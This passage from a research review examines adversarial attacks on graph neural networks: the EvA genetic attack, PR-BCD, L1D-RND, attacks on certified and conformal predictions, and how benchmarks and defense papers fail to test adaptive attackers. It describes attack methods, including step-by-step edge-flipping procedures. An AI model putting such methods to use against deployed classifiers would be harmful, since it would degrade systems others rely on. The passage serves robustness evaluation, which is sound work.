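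EvA can use accuracy directly as the fitness because a genetic algorithm only has to rank its candidates. Accuracy can take enough different values to rank the candidates when a few hundred nodes are under attack. With a single target, every unsuccessful candidate would tie, so EvA uses the tanh margin instead.

### Why an earlier genetic attack failed

Dai and colleagues tried a genetic attack on graphs in 2018, as a baseline for a reinforcement learning method, but gradient attacks soon overtook it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues reimplemented the genetic attack and then changed its parts. The next table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy on Cora ML, which was 81.07% without an attack.

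| Version | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack, reimplemented | 78.86 | 76.86 |
| With the new mutation | 72.52 | 68.75 |
| With accuracy as fitness | 54.02 | 48.32 |
| With both (EvA) | 52.95 | 41.99 |

(Another table in the same paper gives the 2018 attack almost exactly the figures in the second row, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.)

Most of the improvement came from changing the fitness function from cross-entropy to accuracy. The 2018 attack used cross-entropy, which wastes edge flips in a search just as it does in a gradient attack. With accuracy as the fitness function, the new mutation added only one point at a 5% budget but six at 10%.

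The choice of loss does not explain why EvA beats PR-BCD, because PR-BCD already maximizes the tanh margin and EvA was only slightly weaker with that loss than with accuracy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima, perturbations that no small change improves, while EvA's varied population can escape them. The two attacks also chose different edges. Both used most of their budget on nodes with few neighbors, but EvA used more of its budget than PR-BCD did on well-connected nodes and on nodes with large margins.

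### Results against PR-BCD

In the version presented at ICLR 2026, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA beats the best earlier attack by about 11% on average, which appears to mean percentage points of accuracy. In the 2025 version, the gap between EvA and PR-BCD averages 10.4 points across four undefended models, three citation graphs and six budgets. The gap grows from about two points at a 1% budget to 15 at 10%. The following table gives some of the accuracies (in percent), all from the inductive setting.

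| Model and graph | PR-BCD, 1% | EvA, 1% | PR-BCD, 10% | EvA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora ML | 76.4 | 74.8 | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| GAT, Cora ML | 70.1 | 64.2 | 49.6 | 15.3 |
| GPRGNN, Cora ML | 75.0 | 72.5 | 57.9 | 42.2 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 87.4 | 86.7 | 74.3 | 58.3 |
| GCN, PubMed | 75.0 | 72.6 | 55.5 | 42.9 |

Each budget is a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes. Cora ML had 281 test nodes, so a 5% budget allows roughly 75 to 80 edge flips. With that budget, EvA made the GCN misclassify 79 more nodes, about one per flip, while PR-BCD made it misclassify 41 more.

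EvA's lead over PR-BCD was smaller on two graphs of products that Amazon customers often buy together. With a 10% budget, EvA reduced accuracy to 67.0% on the first graph, compared with 71.6% for PR-BCD, and to 60.1% on the second, compared with 62.0%.

EvA also lost some comparisons. In the transductive setting on Cora ML, PR-BCD was slightly stronger against the GCN at a budget of 20%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also built a version of EvA that respects a local budget for every node, as LR-BCD does. After each round, it ranks the flips in a candidate by how often they occur in the population and keeps those that fit the local budgets. In their own results for PubMed with a 20% budget, this version left the GCN at 60.5%, while LR-BCD reduced it to 54.1%, although they describe their version as consistently better.

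For single targets on Cora ML, PR-BCD did better when the attacker could flip only one edge, and EvA did better with two or more flips. With up to ten flips, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. This fits the argument about interactions, since a single flip has nothing to interact with. But the 2025 version doesn't compare EvA with greedy brute force, which would probably have matched or beaten both attacks with one flip.

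### Large graphs

As the graph grows, the search space grows too, and random mutations become less likely to hit useful edges. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore divide the attacked nodes into groups and give each group a share of the budget. EvA attacks the groups one at a time, starting each attack from the graph as altered by the previous one.

On ogbn-arxiv, the divided search used 98 groups of about 500 nodes, with 45 candidates and 300 rounds per group. At a budget of 10%, it reduced the GCN's accuracy from 70.5% to 47.6%, whereas the undivided search reduced it only to 63.5%. Any perturbation that the divided search finds is also available to the undivided one, so the undivided search stopped at least 15.9 points short of the best attack. At a budget of 1%, it was slightly weaker than PR-BCD, leaving accuracy at 66.9%, compared with 66.3% for PR-BCD.

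Dividing the nodes also made PR-BCD considerably stronger, though still weaker than EvA. PR-BCD with the largest block that fit on one GPU did worse than either attack with divided nodes. Part of EvA's advantage on large graphs therefore comes from dividing the nodes, which a gradient attack can also do.

### Defended models

Like brute force, EvA adapts to any defense automatically, with no need to repair gradients.

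On Cora ML, EvA pushed many models below an MLP's accuracy with a budget of about 5%, but needed at least 20% to do the same to the Soft Median. According to an online summary of the conference version, Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked three other defenses from the 2022 re-evaluation. The next table gives the summary's accuracies for Cora ML, in percent.

| Defense | PR-BCD, 5% | EvA, 5% | PR-BCD, 10% | EvA, 10% |
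|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-GCN | 73 | 54 | 70 | 41 |
| GNNGuard | 70 | 55 | 66 | 45 |
| RGCN | 68 | 59 | 63 | 52 |
| Soft Median | 73 | 69 | 68 | 62 |

SVD-GCN is the most accurate of the four under PR-BCD with a 10% budget and the least accurate under EvA. This reversal would make sense if the decomposition's unstable gradient had weakened the PR-BCD attack. The Soft Median's accuracy is only six points lower under EvA than under PR-BCD, so its robustness does not seem to depend on misleading gradients.

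But EvA does not replace analyzing a defense. Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML to 9% with a 5% budget, using an attack that targeted its weakness at the hubs, while EvA left it at 54%. The two studies used different splits and budgets, and EvA attacked far fewer nodes, which probably included few of the hubs. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a general search can miss a weakness that a person would find by studying the model.

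EvA also provides an independent check on adversarial training. On Cora ML with a 10% budget, training GPRGNN on PR-BCD perturbations raised its accuracy under PR-BCD from 57.9% to 65.1%. Under EvA, the same training raised it from 42.2% to 56.9%. The gain is probably real, since it was larger under an attack that uses no gradients and was not used in training. The GCN's gain was also slightly larger under EvA, at seven points instead of six. However, testing with PR-BCD alone would have overstated the trained GCN's accuracy under attack by 15 points. Training on EvA's perturbations helped little more than training on PR-BCD's, and it helped GPRGNN slightly less.

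### Attacks on certificates

EvA only needs a number to rank candidate perturbations, so it can attack quantities other than accuracy. One is the certified ratio, the share of nodes whose predictions are certified as robust.

These experiments use randomized smoothing, the same kind of majority-vote certificate that Gosch and colleagues used. In the test on edges, each random copy of the graph was made by deleting each existing edge with a probability of 40% and adding each missing one with a probability of 0.1%. The certificate covered up to three deleted edges. With these settings, a class needs about 97% of the votes to be guaranteed a majority after three deletions. If an attack lowers the winning class's share of a node's votes from 98% to 95%, the prediction stays the same but the node loses its certificate.

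EvA searched for flips that push as many nodes as possible below this threshold. Rerunning the vote for every candidate would take too long, so during the search EvA reused random copies of the clean graph and redrew only the entries that a candidate had flipped. The final measurement used properly drawn copies. Against an adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora ML, a 5% budget pushed certified accuracy, the share of nodes that are both correct and certified, below the accuracy of an MLP. The accuracy of the majority vote hardly changed, so a defender who checked it on labeled nodes would not notice the attack.

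EvA makes the certification method less useful by leaving far fewer nodes with a guarantee, but it does not disprove any certificate. A certificate issued on the clean graph still holds for up to three deletions, but EvA makes many more changes, including additions. Any certificates that remain on the altered graph are also valid, but they apply to perturbations of that graph.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) also describes attacks on the confidence of models, in this case ones that classify whole graphs. It found that an existing attack meant to make models underconfident was ineffective on graphs, and that GNNs were highly sensitive to edge changes. It therefore treats the attack as a constrained discrete problem and introduces a new search algorithm for it.

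### Attacks on conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each node a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The defender needs calibration nodes, which are labeled nodes that the model did not train on. In a simple version, the defender chooses a cutoff so that the model gives the true label at least that probability on 90% of the calibration nodes. Each node's set then includes every class at or above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.2, a node with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a set of two labels.

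The attacker can reduce coverage, the share of test nodes whose sets contain the true label, by pushing the true class below the cutoff, or can make the sets larger. If the probabilities become 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the set contains all three labels, so it includes the true one but rules nothing out. Both objectives are hard to optimize with gradients because they depend on a cutoff that comes from ranking the calibration nodes. EvA uses coverage or average set size directly as its fitness. The attacker doesn't know which nodes the defender will use for calibration, so EvA treats all the unlabeled nodes as calibration nodes during the search.

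On Cora ML, the GCN's coverage fell quickly as the budget grew, and more slowly after adversarial training. The attack on set size worked against both models. The theorem behind the method still holds, but it assumes that the test and calibration nodes are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. An attacker who alters the graph to harm the test nodes violates this assumption, so an ordinary conformal guarantee offers no protection against deliberate changes to the graph. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) is part of a line of research on keeping prediction sets reliable under noise and adversarial perturbations.

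### The cost of searching

With 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds, EvA evaluates up to 512,000 altered graphs. In the same experiments, PR-BCD took 600 steps, and each step also required computing a gradient. EvA can join many altered graphs into one large graph and run the model on all of them at once, which saves time but uses more memory.

Extra computation hardly helped PR-BCD, so the comparison is less unfair than it looks. On PubMed, the two attacks did about equally well when each had less than a minute. EvA then improved with more rounds and larger populations, while PR-BCD barely improved with more steps or with blocks of up to four million pairs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues do not report using the extra time for random restarts of PR-BCD, though restarts had helped PGD against ProGNN in 2022.

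The number of model runs matters more to a real attacker than to a researcher, because querying a deployed system half a million times may exceed usage limits or attract attention. Akhondzadeh and colleagues leave a version of EvA that needs fewer queries to future work. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that a search guided only by query feedback is inefficient and unstable. Its attack adds new nodes to a graph using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of earlier choices. Poisoning is harder for EvA because every candidate would require training a new model.

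EvA also doesn't guarantee that the perturbation it finds is the worst one. More computation kept lowering the models' accuracies, which suggests that the reported figures are still too high. The exact method of Liu and colleagues computes the worst-case margin instead of searching for a low one, so running both methods on small problems would show how close EvA gets to the worst case.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest combining search with gradients, which is an obvious next step. EvA's first population could include the graph that PR-BCD finds. Since EvA keeps its best candidates, the result would be at least as strong as PR-BCD's, and the search could then look for combinations of flips that PR-BCD did not find.

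## Benchmarks from 2021 to 2026 and the dispute over realistic attackers

EvA can run the defended model half a million times. Two large benchmarks, from 2021 and 2026, give the attacker much less access to the model. Most of their tests use transfer attacks, because the designers think real attackers rarely know which defense they face. The resulting rankings of defenses differ considerably from those under adaptive attack.

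### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

By 2021, papers on graph attacks and defenses used different datasets, splits and budgets, so their results were hard to compare. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) introduced GRB, a library with fixed datasets, shared code and public leaderboards. In one GRB scenario the attacker modifies the existing graph, and in the other the attacker adds new nodes. Zheng, Zou and colleagues consider adding nodes more realistic, since changing existing nodes usually requires access to them.

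Both scenarios use evasion attacks in the inductive setting. Zheng and colleagues rejected the transductive setting of an earlier competition because a defender who has seen all the original nodes can memorize them and recognize the new ones. Gosch and colleagues made a similar argument about edges two years later. GRB also doesn't require changes to be unnoticeable, because a defender without the original graph can't compare it with the altered one.

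GRB's five graphs range from 2,680 nodes to 659,574. Nodes with few neighbors are easier to attack, so the benchmark removes the 5% of test nodes with the fewest neighbors and the 5% with the most, then divides the rest into easy, medium and hard groups by their number of neighbors. On the largest graph, the three groups average 2, 5 and 13 neighbors.

To score a defense, GRB sorts its accuracies under the various attacks from lowest to highest and computes a weighted average:

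$$s=\sum_i w_i s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/i^2}{\sum_j 1/j^2}$$

If three attacks leave a model with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, the score is 53.5%, while the plain average is 60%. The score is therefore close to the worst case, but only among the attacks in the library.

The names of these attacks can be misleading. In the scenario with modified graphs, the attack called PGD changes edges at random and uses gradients only to adjust node features, unlike the PGD attack on edges that Xu and colleagues introduced.

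The next table gives percent accuracy under attacks that add nodes to the largest graph. The middle column is the average over ten models, nine of which have some defense. The last column is for a GAT with adversarial training.

| Attack | Average of ten models | GAT with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| FGSM | 65.9 | 68.0 |
| PGD | 65.9 | 68.0 |
| Random nodes | 65.8 | 67.7 |
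| SPEIT | 64.4 | 68.0 |
| TDGIA | 60.8 | 67.7 |

Adding random nodes did at least as much damage as the two standard gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD. TDGIA, an attack designed for adding nodes, reduced an ordinary GAT's accuracy from 68.0% to 56.6% but had almost no effect on the adversarially trained one. That model was slightly more accurate under three of the attacks than under no attack. The table doesn't show whether the model is robust or whether the perturbations, which were computed on a surrogate, miss its weaknesses.

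Zheng and colleagues used transfer attacks because they think the most common real case is a trained model that its owner deploys without revealing how it works. They also accept Kerckhoffs' principle, and write that nobody can expect to keep a defense completely secret. They therefore test every attack against many defenses and every defense against many attacks, so that both sides aim for methods that work in general. But this favors attacks that do moderate damage to every defense over an attack that destroys one particular defense, which is the kind a defender should expect under Kerckhoffs' principle.

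### The 2026 benchmark

The May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues covers several things that GRB left out. It uses local attacks, tests them before and after training, and includes graphs in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. It took 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were for choosing the models' settings.

For every model, surrogate, and data split, Ngo and colleagues tried a grid of settings and kept the one with the best validation accuracy on the clean graph. Compared with using fixed settings, this changed the error rates of the undefended models by about five percentage points on average and by as much as 21. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally more vulnerable. Mujkanovic and colleagues had instead looked for settings that made each defense robust to adaptive attacks. Choosing by clean accuracy is closer to what an ordinary user would do,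 but it may miss a defense's most robust settings.

The six graphs are Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, Chameleon, Squirrel and ogbn-arxiv. The attacks are Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack (which speeds up Nettack's search by considering only nodes in certain structural positions) and a simple new baseline called L1D-RND. Besides four undefended GNNs, the results cover nine defended models, though the paper's abstract gives the number as eight:

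- Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard, GRAND, RUNG and RobustGCN, which is another name for RGCN;
- ElasticGNN, one of the models with an $\ell_1$ penalty;
- GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from its strongest spectral patterns and then prunes it;
- GCORN, which constrains the network's weight matrices;
- NoisyGNN.

Ngo and colleagues left out adversarial training because it needs a clean graph, which a defender usually doesn't have after a poisoning attack.

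Each test used 50 target nodes that the model had classified correctly: ten with the most neighbors, ten with the fewest, ten with the largest margins, ten with the smallest margins and ten chosen at random. Earlier studies had mostly followed Nettack's selection, which ignores the number of neighbors. Selecting by number of neighbors as well lowered the measured error rates by 9.8 points on average. Across the undefended models on Cora, three of the strongest attacks caused errors on 88% of nodes with one neighbor and 6% of those with 14.

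Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests exaggerated how fragile GNNs are. However, their 2026 experiments gave every target the same budget of one to five edge flips, which is a small change for a node with a hundred neighbors. In 2018, when Nettack's budget grew with the number of neighbors, nodes with many neighbors were only slightly safer than others. The 2026 result shows that a few flips seldom change the prediction for such a node, but not that it is safe from an attacker who can add many edges.

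### How the rankings changed

Against undefended models on the three citation graphs, Nettack had the best average rank of the seven attacks, at 1.64. On Chameleon and Squirrel, it ranked second-worst, at 5.48, while FGA moved up from second place to first.

The ranking of attacks also depended on how closely the victim resembled the surrogate. PR-BCD, which used a GCN as its surrogate, beat Nettack in 10 of 15 evasion tests on the GCN. Against the other three undefended architectures, it performed worse than even FGA.

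When Ngo and colleagues tested attacks on ogbn-arxiv, only three finished within the 120-hour limit. With five flips per target, SGA made a GCN misclassify 58.7% of the targets and PR-BCD 39.3%. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues had found PR-BCD more effective than SGA on the same graph, but they ran PR-BCD directly on the GCN under attack, whereas Ngo and colleagues transferred its perturbations from a separately trained GCN. The budgets and targets also differed, so the transfer may not explain the whole reversal.

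Among the defenses, GNNGuard did best on the citation graphs. With one flip after training, its error rate averaged 5.0% over the three graphs and seven attacks. On Cora, static PR-BCD caused errors on 32.1% of the GCN's targets and 8.1% of GNNGuard's. But GNNGuard did worse than the GCN in the 2022 tests with global adaptive evasion attacks. The two results are compatible, because the 2026 attacks were local and didn't account for GNNGuard's filter, but they could lead a user to opposite conclusions about whether to use GNNGuard.

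Some defended models were easier to mislead than the undefended GCN. On the Squirrel dataset, one flip misled NoisyGNN on an average of 57% of targets across the attacks, compared with 39% for the GCN.

### A baseline that needs no model

L1D-RND uses neither gradients nor a surrogate. It changes the edges of a target node as follows:

1. Choose at random whether to add an edge or delete one.
2. To add an edge, draw a random sample of nodes that are not neighbors of the target, and connect the target to the one with the most neighbors.
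3. To delete an edge, draw a random sample of the target's original neighbors. Remove the one for which the feature values of the node and its own neighbors add up to the largest total, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The attack took 0.17 seconds to make one flip on each of 50 targets in Cora, compared with 159 seconds for PR-BCD. It was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models on the citation graphs. But Ngo and colleagues summarize 45 evasion tests on defended models, and it was the most damaging attack in 19 of them. Against GRAND on the citation graphs, it ranked first in 26 of 30 tests.

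The next table shows the percentage of targets misclassified on Cora after one flip. The first column of figures averages over the six published attacks, which all used a GCN or linearized GCN as their surrogate.

| Model | Six published attacks | L1D-RND |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29.0 | 13.2 |
| GRAND | 13.3 | 34.1 |
| GNNGuard | 7.5 | 6.3 |

GRAND looks less than half as vulnerable as the GCN under the published attacks, but more than twice as vulnerable under L1D-RND. With two flips, L1D-RND misled GRAND on 63.5% of its targets. None of the seven attacks misled the GCN on more than 53.9%. GRAND's apparent advantage therefore disappears under the most damaging of the seven attacks.

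Ngo and colleagues nevertheless call GRAND the second-best defense on the citation graphs. With one flip on Cora, its error rate averaged over all seven attacks is 16%, against 27% for the GCN. If we apply GRB's weighting to the same error rates, the gap shrinks to about 27% for GRAND and 31% for the GCN. Averaging makes a defense look good when most attacks miss its weak point, even if one finds it.

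The paper suggests that L1D-RND works because it connects targets to hubs and because its changes differ from those that defense designers prepared for. In separate tests, adding edges was often more effective than deleting them. L1D-RND's success also shows how much a static benchmark can gain from attacks that don't all derive from the same surrogate.

### Static and adaptive PR-BCD

Ngo and colleagues cite the warning by Mujkanovic and colleagues that graph research has not yet learned from the weak evaluations of image defenses. They ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD, but only on ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and call the difference from the static version marginal. They treat attacks designed around a defense's particular mechanism as out of scope.

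Their tables label one version "PR-BCD" and the other "PR-BCD (NA)". In the main text, NA means non-adaptive. The caption for the citation graphs says the reverse, while the caption for the Wikipedia graphs agrees with the main text. The NA figures for RobustGCN on the Wikipedia graphs are identical to those in the main static results, so NA most likely means static throughout. On that reading, these are the percentages of targets misclassified on Cora after an evasion attack:

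| Model and attack | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustGCN, static | 32.4 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 64.9 |
| RobustGCN, adaptive | 27.7 | 49.3 | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| ElasticGNN, static | 24.7 | 32.0 | 41.6 | 50.4 |
| ElasticGNN, adaptive | 24.8 | 30.7 | 37.9 | 50.1 |

The adaptive attack on RobustGCN did worse than the static one at every budget. An attacker with access to the defended model can always test the static perturbation on it and keep whichever perturbation does more damage, so the adaptive attack must have been poorly optimized. If the "adaptive" and "static" labels were swapped, knowing the defense raised the error rate from 49.3% to 58.0% at two flips, which is more than a marginal increase. In either case, the results don't support the conclusion that knowing the defense makes little difference.

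RGCN and ElasticGNN were also poor choices for measuring the effect of adaptive attacks. RGCN was one of the two defenses whose scores fell least when the attack became adaptive in the 2022 evasion tests on Cora ML, and Hou and colleagues had not known how to attack ElasticGNN adaptively.

Neither RobustGCN nor ElasticGNN deletes edges below a similarity cutoff, so the adaptive attack did not have to take gradients through one. Its results therefore don't show how well GNNGuard, which uses such a cutoff and had the most impressive scores against static attacks, would withstand an adaptive attack.

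Running PR-BCD unchanged on GNNGuard might not settle the question either. PR-BCD starts new edges at small weights, where they may get no gradient unless the researcher moves the cutoff, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did. Without that change, the attack could easily be no stronger than a static one, and the researcher might report another marginal difference.

### How much does a real attacker know?

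Ngo and colleagues defend their scope on practical grounds. In deployment, they argue, neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's model or strategy. A company estimating its likely losses may care more about ordinary attackers than about the worst possible perturbation. Standard attacks also allow a fair comparison of many defenses, whereas adaptive attacks can take days of expert work and vary in quality.

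The case for worst-case testing is that attackers learn. Defense papers and their code are public, and a fraudster whose first accounts get caught can try a different pattern. Designing attacks also probably takes less and less expert work, since AI agents have already devised strong attacks on language models without human help. A static test measures a defense against attackers who haven't reacted to it, so its result can become outdated once many people use the defense.

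The attacker in the 2026 benchmark is also oddly limited. It has the training data and labels, which a company might guard closely, but it always uses a GCN or a linearized GCN as its surrogate. With the same data, it could train all nine published defenses, compute perturbations on each, and look for flips that work on several of them. This would still be a transfer attack, because the attacker wouldn't know which defense is in use. In 2022, graphs perturbed to attack ProGNN also proved effective at poisoning other models, so this attacker would probably do much better than one that considers only the GCN.

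An attacker who can see the model's predictions needs even less knowledge. Brute force and EvA adapt to a defense using only its outputs. GRB's rules also allow a limited number of queries. The number of queries is a more useful way to describe a realistic attacker than whether the attacker has full knowledge or none. It would be small for a system that blocks suspicious accounts quickly and large for one that the attacker can copy and run locally.

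So the practical argument justifies testing weaker attackers, but it doesn't justify the particular weak attacker that most static tests use.

### How designers test recent defenses

The designers of a defense know how it works, so they are in the best position to attack it. Yet in several of the following papers from 2025 and 2026, the main tests still use attacks that aren't adapted to the defense. The papers are a small, unsystematic sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common adaptive testing is.

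Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *β-GNN*, combine a GNN with an MLP:

$$\hat y=\beta\,\hat y_{\text{GNN}}+(1-\beta)\,\hat y_{\text{MLP}}$$

β-GNN learns the weight $\beta$ while training both networks. If an attacker has damaged the graph, $\beta$ should fall and shift the prediction toward the MLP. The experiments test this only for poisoning, using Metattack and Nettack, and the Nettack graphs come from earlier papers. Neither attack was optimized against β-GNN.

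β-GNN's largest gain on the citation graphs was on PubMed, where it raised a GCN's accuracy from 68.9% to 83.1% with five changed edges per target. The MLP alone reached 85.8%, so even here ignoring the graph would have been more accurate. An adaptive attacker might keep $\beta$ high during training by leaving the labeled nodes' neighborhoods intact and using the whole budget on the test nodes.

*KCES* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) deletes edges before training. It computes a complexity score for the whole graph that bounds the test error of a two-layer GNN. Each edge's score is how much the graph's complexity changes when that edge is removed, and the method deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores. The main tests use Metattack, Nettack, random edges, MINMAX, and DICE, which tends to delete edges within classes and add edges between them. These attacks all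 alter the graph before the defense cleans it, so none of them takes the edge scores into account.

Jia and colleagues argue that KCES avoids overfitting to known attacks because its scores don't depend on the attack. Wu and colleagues made the same argument for the Jaccard filter in 2019. The scores depend only on the graph, the node features and labels guessed by a clustering algorithm, so an attacker with the same data can compute them and look for harmful edges with low scores. The formula also uses the absolute change in complexity. If removing one edge lowers the complexity from 10 to 8 and removing another raises it to 12, both edges get a score of 2, although the first edge makes learning harder and the second makes it easier.

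*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) also scores every edge, in this case by how well it withstands perturbations, and prunes the graph based on those scores. An adaptive test would have to search for harmful edges that score well.

The edge-adding attack in the 2026 paper on intrusion detection picks machines at random. A real intruder could do this, but the attack is not optimized against the detector. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani's 2026 defense comes closer to adaptive testing because its training perturbations depend on the current model, but these perturbations change only node features.

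The cost of repeatedly querying language models is another reason researchers use static tests. *TrustGLM* (2025), a benchmark for language models that work with graphs, avoids this cost by computing its edge changes in advance on a surrogate such as a GCN. It tests adversarial training as a defense. Although the cost is a real obstacle for researchers, it is a weak reason to trust the model, because an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to pay for the queries.

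GALGuard, the defense in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, uses a language model to correct altered node features and then applies existing GNN defenses to the edges. One of these defenses is a cleaning rule credited to Wu and colleagues, which appears to be the Jaccard filter. If it is, an attacker could start from the adaptive attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues used against that filter in 2022.

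*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* reports that defenses which clean the graph can lower accuracy compared with no defense, in one case by 31.7 points. The paper also describes an "adaptive" strategy that future attackers could use, which changes either edges or text, depending on which raises a surrogate model's loss more. Because the strategy adapts to the surrogate and not to the defense, it would still be a transfer attack.

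Exceptions include the 2024 GOOD-AT paper, which attacks its own defense in two ways, and *RGDM*, which has an adaptive test in its appendix. But the 2026 survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* lists GNNGuard and ProGNN as defenses and illustrates robustness with a sketched curve in which a robust design loses accuracy slowly as the attack grows.
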